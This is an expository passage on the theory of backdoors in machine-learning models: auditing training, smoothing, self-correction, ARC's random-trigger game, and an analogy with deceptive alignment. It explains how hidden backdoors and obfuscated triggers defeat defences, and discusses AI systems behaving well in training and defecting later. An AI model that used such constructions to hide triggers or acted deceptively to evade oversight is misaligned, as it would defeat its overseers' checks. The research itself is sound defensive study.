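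Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training process by proving a weaker claim about the finished model's test score. The provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the provider proves the committed model's score on them without revealing the weights. Because the commitment comes first, the provider cannot tune the model to the test. For the operations that their prototype covers, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the certificate verifies only a score on a held-out test, and a model with an undetectable backdoor passes such tests by definition.

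The other approach is to repeat parts of the training and compare results. Computers round after every addition, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest runs of the same program diverge. An auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest trainer can use to hide tampering. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed these differences by forcing every chip to use the same order and rounding. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose steps anyone can replay, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps.

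Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. For OPEN-1B, they therefore replaced the built-in generators with one that computes each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. A bank that wants to regenerate a first layer from an agreed seed needs the same kind of generator. Someone who replays the computation can check that the model follows from its seed, but cannot tell how many seeds the trainer tried first.

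Two other systems replay only selected parts of a run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay, and report little extra work for trainers of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a prototype for outsourced fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters. The prototype uses sealed records of the loss and the size of each update to choose which intervals to replay. In tests on a smaller model, this reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% for changes to the learning rate, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates that the records failed to flag.

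Random spot checks are a poor defence against tampering with the initial weights. An auditor who replays a random 1% of the steps has only a 1% chance of checking the step that sets those weights, so the auditor should always regenerate them. Replaying other steps is still necessary, because a provider who cannot tamper with the first layer could tamper with something else.

### Further training

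A client who cannot check how a model was trained can still change it before use. The obvious way is to train it further by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a chosen measure of error, called the loss.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training with gradient descent can fail completely to remove a backdoor. For every network of depth d, there is one of depth d + 1 that gives the same output on every input and that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss the client chooses. The second network is larger by at most a constant factor. It has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight leaves every output the same. Gradient descent calculates its adjustments from the effects of such changes, so every adjustment is zero.

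A client who tried to train this network would notice that its weights did not change, so trying to train it is an efficient white-box test. The theorem therefore does not provide a backdoor that is both immune to training and hidden from someone who reads the weights. It also covers only gradient descent, and a client could use other methods, such as changing many weights at once or training a new network on the old one's outputs.

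Most natural versions of the signature backdoor resist further training even without this construction. The signature check gives the same negative result on every input the client can produce, so gradient descent does not change it.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well the cosine backdoor survives training that also changes the first layer. If the client retrains only the output weights, the backdoor survives because the key works with any output weights. The collision backdoor also survives any retraining that leaves the first layer unchanged and meets the theorem's conditions on the later layers. For cosine networks, the reliable repair is to draw a new first layer and train new output weights, which amounts to training the network again.

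### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the client uses the model. Instead of evaluating the model h at the input x, the client adds random noise t to x many times and averages the results:

$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\,h(x+t)\,], \qquad t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

For models with outputs between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how much a change to the input can move the smoothed output:

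$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

The first bound holds for every h, including one that an attacker designed with smoothing in mind. The second bound limits the loss of accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The client does not need to rely on these conditions, because it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data.

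The average is easy to estimate because the number of noisy copies needed does not depend on the size of the model. About 1,100 copies give an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% probability. Getting within 0.01 with the same probability takes about 106,000.

To choose σ, the client has to know roughly how far a backdoored input can lie from the original. The first bound is useless if σ is too small, and the model loses its accuracy if σ is too large. An example in the 2022 paper assumes that L is at most d^(−3/4) and that the model's average error is ε, and sets σ to εd^(1/4). With 10,000 inputs and an error of 0.1, the smoothed model's error is at most 0.3, and no change shorter than about 0.065 can move its output by more than a quarter. This guarantee doesn't cover even the shorter of the two cosine keys calculated earlier for a network of this size, which has a length of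 about 6. If the key grows with d as the theorem for cosine networks describes, the guarantee covers it only when the network has at least about 10²⁰ inputs.

There is also a more basic obstacle for cosine networks. Adding the key ω reverses the decision at almost every point, including the noisy copies of an input. The average for the altered input is therefore the negative of the average for the original,

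$$\tilde h(x+\omega) \approx -\tilde h(x),$$

however much noise the client adds. Both averages can only satisfy the first bound by being close to zero when σ is much larger than the key. Strong noise thus leaves the bank with a model that hardly prefers approval to rejection for anyone, and weak noise leaves the key working. Goldwasser and colleagues warn of this possibility in general terms: a backdoor may need so much noise to neutralise it that the model becomes useless on clean inputs as well.

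Smoothing does better against the simplest signature backdoor, because noise that alters a single bit of a signature makes it invalid. But an attacker who knows the noise level can add an error-correcting code so that the altered input tolerates the noise. Attacking only a few particular inputs is even easier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) note in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of each chosen input. The average over that neighbourhood is then wrong too, while the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

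Smoothing cannot help against collisions between distant inputs. It limits how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, but in a collision, a large change to the input hardly affects the output. If applying the key changes the output by at most δ at every input, it also changes the average over noisy inputs by at most δ, so the smoothed model has the same collision.

A secret random matrix chosen by the client would be more useful here. Before treating two images as the same, the client could multiply both by this matrix and check that the results are also close. The provider's key is unrelated to the client's matrix, so it would typically move the result as far as any other change of the same length.

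### Correcting a faulty program

Smoothing queries the model near the input in question, which is where an attacker has most reason to corrupt it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query it at random points elsewhere and work out the answer from those. They introduce the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong results on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

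$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

Suppose the user wants to compute 123 + 456 modulo 1,000, with u = 700. The first call to P gives 823, the second gives 756, and the third adds them to get 579, the correct answer. If P is wrong only on (123, 456), the user still gets the correct answer because none of the three calls uses that input.

Each call fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed in about 61% of attempts. The user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, without ever looking for the faulty inputs. After 101 attempts, the chance that fewer than half are correct is about 1%, and after 1,001 it is below one in a billion.

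The example depends on the faults being random. An attacker could instead make P wrong on every pair of numbers that adds up to 579. This affects only one addition in 1,000, but the third call always uses such a pair, so the procedure fails every time for 123 + 456. A defence against deliberate faults has to ensure that each query, taken on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The model's measured accuracy then limits how often each query can return a wrong answer.

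### What the 2024 theorems guarantee

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count a correction as successful if, whatever model the attacker supplied, the corrected answers are essentially those of a clean model, which depends only on the real data and the defender's own choices. The clean model may make mistakes, but the attacker cannot influence which ones. The definition assumes nothing about how well the attacker hid the backdoor, so it covers both statistical and computational hiding. It does require the delivered model to be accurate on average, which the client can test, and the true labels to have a simple mathematical structure, which the client usually has to assume.

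The first theorem concerns inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the values. The theorem gives a two-step repair that applies when the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value.

1. The defender queries the delivered model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all parities with large weights. If the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true one. A cut-off at τ/2 therefore gives the correct list of parities, whatever the attacker did elsewhere.
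2. The defender estimates the weights of these parities from its own labelled examples and builds a new model from them.

The new model depends on the attacker's model only through a list that the true labels already determine. Its distribution is therefore within negligible total variation distance of a clean model's, and even a computationally unbounded test could not find a trace of the backdoor in it.

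The other theorems concern labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs. The defender corrects one answer at a time. To find the answer at x*, it draws two points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed on its own. It queries the model at both points, extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at x*, and takes the median of the estimates over many repetitions. A polynomial of degree d requires d + 1 points on the line.

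In the table, s is the security parameter, and the procedure fails with probability negligible in s. The repaired model has a mean squared error of at most ε₁, and the delivered model has a mean squared error of at most ε₀.

| True labels close to | Result | Queries to the model | Labelled examples | Accuracy the delivered model needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier-heavy function | A new model | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Order of (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)) | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |
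| Linear function | One answer, within δ | Order of s | None | Within δ/20n on most inputs |
| Polynomial of degree d | One answer, within δ | Order of ds | None | Within δ/O(nd²)^d on most inputs |

These query counts are small compared with the number of examples needed to learn from scratch. Learning a linear function of n inputs requires on the order of n labelled examples, and learning a polynomial of degree d requires at least n raised to a power proportional to d. Boolean functions of degree log n, which include decision trees of that depth, are Fourier-heavy with τ = 2/n. The defender can repair a model of such a function in polynomial time, although researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples alone.

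The accuracy requirements are much harder to meet. For decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 input variables, the delivered model must be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. Even checking this would take tens of millions of labelled examples. For trees of depth 3, the limit is one in 2,304.

The linear method magnifies errors in high dimensions because random points in a ball lie close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, they are typically 99% of the way from the centre to the surface. If x* is at the centre, the two points on the line are therefore only about 0.01 apart but almost 1 away from x*, so extending the line to x* multiplies small errors by about 100. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 dimensions, the factor is nearly a billion, ignoring constants.

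Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues improve the result for the linear case when the noise in the true labels is harmless. The defender can compare the model's answers with some labelled examples to estimate and subtract any systematic error the attacker built in. An accuracy of δ/n then gives an answer within δ/n^(1/10), and the attacker can no longer shift the average answer, though it can still make the answers more scattered.

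These methods have to assume something about the data. If the labels follow no pattern, a correct answer to one query gives no information about other inputs, and repairing a model with black-box queries is no easier than learning from examples. Vitaly Feldman proved a related result in 2009: a learner that must cope with every possible distribution of inputs gains essentially nothing from choosing its queries. The 2024 theorems therefore assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, over a convex region in the linear and polynomial cases. Loan applications and photographs are not uniformly distributed, and their labels are rarely as close to a low-degree polynomial as those cases assume. The paper presents the results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

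The collision backdoor falls outside these theorems, because it affects embeddings, for which there are usually no true labels to recover.

### When correcting is easier than detecting

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether a defender who can correct a model's answers can also tell which inputs are malicious. In their setting, an honest trainer builds a model f, and an attacker who can query it submits an input designed to cause a mistake. A defence by detection must flag every such input on which f is wrong. A defence by mitigation may flag the input or return a correct answer of its own. Both may flag ordinary inputs only with small probability.

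For classification, where each input has one correct label, a task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the model f's answer along with the flag, since that answer is correct whenever the detector raises no flag. A mitigator becomes a detector by comparing its answer with f's and flagging any disagreement. Both conversions are efficient, whereas an earlier result by Florian Tramèr, for attacks that change the input by a limited amount, needed an inefficient one.

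The second conversion fails for generative tasks, where many different answers can be correct. Two good models will usually answer the same request differently, so a disagreement doesn't indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task that provably allows mitigation but not detection. A trainer with K examples can defend by mitigation using on the order of √K fresh examples at the time of use, or roughly 1,000 if K is a million. No defence by detection works, even if the detector has polynomially many examples and the attacker has only a constant number.

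In this task, inputs come in levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input of level k is another input about √k levels higher. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to about level K. The attacker repeatedly feeds the model its own answers until it produces an input too hard for the model to answer. Encryption prevents a detector from recognising the hard inputs, while a mitigator with some fresh examples can answer them. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: a strong form of digital signatures, short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check, and a type of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

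Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer throughout and say that the equivalence for classification is not clearly true for backdoors. One direction of the argument carries over when the self-correction theorems apply. A bank that computes corrected answers can compare them with the delivered classifier's and flag the applications on which they differ. The backdoor can still be undetectable, because the bank obtains such an application only when someone who holds the key submits it.

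## Recognising a trigger input, with and without limits on computation

A bank that runs a delivered classifier can see the application it is about to decide, while an auditor of the weights cannot. Even if the bank cannot tell whether the classifier has a backdoor, it may be able to tell whether a backdoor has changed the answer to this application. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game and work out when a defender can win. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control.

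### The random-trigger game

Both players know a class of functions that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. There is no backdoor key. The attacker only wants to change the answer on one input, the trigger.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution 𝒟 of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from 𝒟 determines the trigger x\*.
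3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses an altered function f\* from the same class, with

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender has the function's full description and the value of ε, and can draw more inputs from 𝒟. It also wins if the attacker's altered function violates the conditions in step 3. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

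In the game for whole models, the auditor receives only the model, and the 2022 white-box constructions show that an efficient auditor can then be unable to detect tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender the input as well. They consider a check at the time of use sufficient when the attacker has only one chance to change the model, because the defender then moves last. A defender who recognises the trigger also knows the original model's answer, since there are only two possible outputs. The self-correction methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have the looser goal of producing answers that are accurate on average, whether or not they match the unaltered model's.

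Because the trigger comes from 𝒟, it looks like any other input, and a filter for strange applications would not catch it. The game therefore does not directly describe the 2022 signature backdoor, whose triggers contain signatures that practically never appear in ordinary applications.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Consider the functions that output 1 on exactly one of the 2ⁿ inputs, with all inputs equally likely. Suppose the attacker could choose both the original and the altered function after seeing the trigger x\*. It could choose an original that outputs 1 on x\* and an altered function that outputs 1 on another random input instead. The alteration would then remove an unusual output at the trigger rather than add one. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases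 have the same distribution, so even a defender with unlimited computation can only guess.

In the actual game, the attacker must choose the original function first. The random trigger is almost certainly not the one input where that function outputs 1, so the altered function must output 1 on the trigger. A defender who raises an alarm whenever the output is 1 is wrong with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million when n is 20.

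### VC dimension

For a defender with unlimited computation, the outcome depends on ε and on a single property of the function class, its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The set of all rules that approve loans up to some limit and reject larger ones has VC dimension 1. For any single amount, one such rule approves it and another rejects it, but no rule rejects a loan of 10,000 and approves one of 20,000. If each rule may also treat one exceptional amount the opposite way, the VC dimension rises to 3. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

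Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon\big).$$

A computationally unbounded defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Otherwise, some attacker can keep the defender's confidence below a fixed level.

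Suppose a bank's loan classifier comes from a class of VC dimension 1,000 and misbehaves on one application in a billion. The bank's held-out test would almost certainly miss this, but a defender with unlimited computation could recognise the trigger with more than 99.998% confidence. The trigger's rarity helps the defender because the classifier's other answers are a nearly perfect record of the original function. If the VC dimension were a billion, an attacker allowed to alter one input in a billion could ensure that no defender does better than guessing.

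The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker labels the d − 1 inputs by coin flips and, if one of them becomes the trigger, reverses its label. A random label is still random after a reversal, so on these inputs the defender can only guess whether the label was reversed, and is wrong half the time.

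### Defending by majority vote

If the defender knew the original function's answer, it could compare that with the answer it received. It has only the delivered function, but even an altered function agrees with the original on nearly all random inputs. The defence adapts a voting method that Steve Hanneke and colleagues used against poisoned training data in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022).

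1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the delivered function.
2. Predict the label of the input in question from these examples alone. A method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most d/m, given m − 1 examples.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times. Raise an alarm if most predictions differ from what the delivered function outputs.

Samples with too few examples give poor predictions, and samples with too many are likely to include an input that the attacker altered. With 1/(5ε) examples per sample, at most a fifth of the samples contain an altered input. Because the samples are independent, the share of contaminated votes almost certainly stays below a quarter with enough repetitions.

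Repetition does not help with inputs that are hard to predict, because all the votes concern the same input and tend to be wrong together. For these inputs, the proof relies only on their being rare. The chance that a quarter or more of the votes fail for this reason is at most 4d/m. This step requires a random trigger, because the error rate d/m applies to a random input. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would pick one on which the prediction method fails.

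Suppose loan amounts are uniformly distributed over the whole numbers from 1 to 100,000, and the original rule approves every amount up to 40,000. The randomly chosen trigger is 73,512, and the attacker alters the rule to approve that amount too, so ε is 1/100,000. Suppose also that each sample has 20,000 amounts.

About 82% of samples do not include 73,512. In those samples, every approved amount is at most 40,000 and every rejected amount is higher, so the natural prediction for 73,512 is rejection. The delivered rule approves it, so the defender raises an alarm. With 101 votes, the chance that samples that include 73,512 form a majority is below one in a billion. The defender is more likely to make a mistake on ordinary amounts within a few units of 40,000, because a sample may not show which side of the limit they fall on. The class has VC dimension 3, so the theorem guarantees a confidence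 of at least 99.95%.

This defender never looks inside the rule. The vote would work equally well if the attacker had buried the exception in unreadable code.

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence without relearning. The defender picks a function at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the delivered function, and compares the two on the given input. Changing the delivered function on a few inputs barely changes these probabilities, so the random function behaves much as it would have without the attack. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they find this approach more promising for real backdoors because a defender could approximate it by adding random noise to a network's weights.

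Both results assume that the original function belongs to the known class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) drops this kind of assumption for poisoned training data. If the attacker can change a fraction η of the examples, the best achievable excess error is on the order of √(dη) when no function in the class fits the clean data perfectly, compared with dη when one does. When d is 10 and η is one in 100,000, that is roughly 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants. A defender who tries to predict a large network with a simpler class of functions might face a similar increase in error, although nobody has proved this for the random-trigger game.

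### What an efficient defender can do

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ, as long as ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ. Some condition on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computation needs the altered inputs to be rare.

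The natural comparison is with efficient probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that is almost always right, whatever the distribution of inputs. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that polynomially many examples contain enough information to learn even arbitrary polynomial-size circuits. The difficulty is the time it takes to find a circuit that fits them.

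| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All of these conditions hold"; parities | Yes | Yes, by relearning and voting |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, uniform inputs | Not known from random examples alone | Yes, by checking the depth of one leaf |
| Random lookup tables | No | Yes, because the attacker has no valid move |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if a number-theoretic problem is hard | Open |
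| All polynomial-size circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Efficient learnability implies efficient defendability, because an efficient learner can make the predictions in the voting method. The learner needs only polynomially many examples, and if ε is small enough, a sample of that size will probably contain no altered input. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 votes.

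The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where all programs can consult a shared source of random bits. A counterexample is a set of 2ⁿ functions, each of which looks up its own independent random bit for every input. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an altered function close to the original, and a defender who never raises an alarm wins. But no polynomial-time learner can learn these functions, because it cannot predict random bits it has not seen.

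This defence works only because attack is impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore enlarge the class so that each function may have one exceptional input, stated openly in its description. Attack is now possible, and the defender counters it by checking whether the given input is the exception. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the shared random bits if one-way functions exist. They did not find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, but they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

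### Decision trees

A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time, chooses the next question according to the answer, and ends at a leaf that gives the output. Its size s is the number of leaves. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count how many different bits the tree read before it answered. It raises an alarm if this number, the depth, satisfies

$$2^{-\text{depth}}\le \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

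A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The original tree has at most s leaves, so the leaves with probability δ/s or less have a total probability of at most δ. An ordinary input to the original tree therefore rarely causes an alarm.

For the altered tree, consider all inputs that reach the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. The two trees disagree on every one of them. Reaching both leaves fixes at most as many bits as the two depths added together, so

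$$2^{-\text{depth in } f}\cdot 2^{-\text{depth in } f^*}\le\varepsilon.$$

The trigger is random, so it probably reaches a shallow leaf in the original tree. If ε, the fraction of inputs the attacker altered, is below δ²/s², the trigger must reach a leaf in the altered tree deep enough to raise the alarm. For trees with 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the defender raises an alarm at depth 17 or more, and the guarantee holds if the attacker altered fewer than one input in ten billion.

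The proof also works for independent bits with unequal probabilities if the defender uses the leaf's probability instead of its depth. It does not cover correlated inputs, and the fields of a loan application, such as income and requested amount, are usually correlated.

Servedio gives a running time of n^O(log s) for learning decision trees under arbitrary distributions. This is more than polynomial when s grows with n. Faster algorithms exist for uniform inputs. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs in almost polynomial time, and cites lower bounds that rule out polynomial time for algorithms that must output a small tree. These bounds do not rule out a polynomial-time PAC learner, because a PAC learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate.

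Polynomial-time algorithms can learn decision trees on uniform inputs if they can choose inputs and see the tree's outputs. A defender who holds the tree can run it on any input, so it could also defend by relearning the tree. This narrows the gap between learning and defending trees, but the depth check is still much faster because it takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no examples.

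Christiano and colleagues call these defences mechanistic because they use how a function computes its answer. Formulas show why such defences are harder to design in general. A defender could look for a logic gate that receives a combination of values which is rare on random inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from the simple formula "the last two bits are both 1" on a single input, yet each of its gates receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is true only if the first n − 1 bits are all 1, so a defender might succeed by simplifying the formula first.

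### Circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender for general polynomial-size circuits does noticeably better than guessing. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to compute an output bit that looks random for each input.

The attack also needs a way to puncture the key. A punctured key still computes the function everywhere except at x\*, and the correct bit at x\* looks random to anyone who has only this key. Cryptographers can build functions with such keys from one-way functions. The altered circuit contains the punctured key and, for x\*, the opposite of the correct bit, so its output differs from the original's on one input out of 2ⁿ.

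The proof compares the original and altered circuits with an intermediate one that stores the punctured key and the correct bit. The intermediate circuit computes the same function as the original, so efficient tests cannot distinguish the two once they are obfuscated. It differs from the altered circuit only in the stored bit, and someone without K cannot tell which value is correct. The obfuscation has to hide the change even from a defender who has the trigger and suspects it.

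An unbounded defender wins this game almost every time. If the inputs have 100 bits and each circuit has a million-bit description, the VC dimension is at most a million and ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the voting method fails with probability below 10⁻²². The total variation distance between the attacker's two cases is therefore close to its maximum of 1, even though every efficient defender has only a negligible advantage.

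Neural networks are about as expressive as Boolean circuits, so the result rules out an efficient defence that works for every network. It does not show that networks produced by ordinary training are this hard to defend, and the obfuscation it assumes is still too slow for practical use.

The attack also requires an attacker who can write the function directly, so it does not contradict Kaneko's theorem, which is about backdoors installed only through training labels. That theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, whereas the defender in the random-trigger game sees at most one trigger and is not told whether the input is a trigger.

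One of Kaneko's experiments tested whether a defender could produce such examples. The backdoored language models gave a fixed response when a prompt contained all of k secret strings. The defender used an existing trigger-search method, Piccolo, to propose prompts, recorded which ones set off the backdoor, and trained a model on the results to recognise triggers. With one or two strings, this took no more examples than training with true labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts did not reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

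### The analogy with deceptive AI systems

Christiano and colleagues study the game as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The original function represents a fully cooperative system, and the altered function represents a deceptive one. The trigger is an input that reveals to the system that it is no longer in training. The training process plays the role of the adversary, since no human attacker is involved.

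ARC argues that the altered inputs would be rare enough for the voting theorem. If the deceptive and cooperative systems disagreed on much more than one training input in d, the bad behaviour would probably show up during training and be removed, as long as the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The constants leave a gap in this argument. Behaviour that appears on one input in 20d would probably not appear in any of d training examples, yet at that rate the theorem does not guarantee detection any better than guessing.

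The random trigger is a more serious weakness in the analogy. A deceptive system would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, so the inputs that trigger misbehaviour would not be random. Relearning the system from its own answers could also produce another deceptive system, because a similar learning process produced the first one. ARC thinks the voting defence exploits the flaw in the analogy and is unlikely to transfer to deceptive systems. Defences that examine how a system reaches its answer might transfer better, since a deceptive system must compute whether it is in training.

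The circuit result raises the concern that a trained network might hide that computation. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated function, but researchers understand little of what happens inside most trained networks. In the cryptographic attack, a defender who knew the original key K could compute the correct bit at x\* and recognise the trigger at once. Drawing on this construction, Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, suggests that studying the training data and watching the model during training may be productive, but no theorem yet shows that a record of ordinary training would be enough to recognise a trigger.

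ARC's research has since moved in this direction. In the 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to the weights, because analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, where someone has obfuscated them. ARC would use this structure to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Detecting individual inputs on which a model reaches its answer by an unusual mechanism is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet stated that goal as a precise mathematical conjecture.
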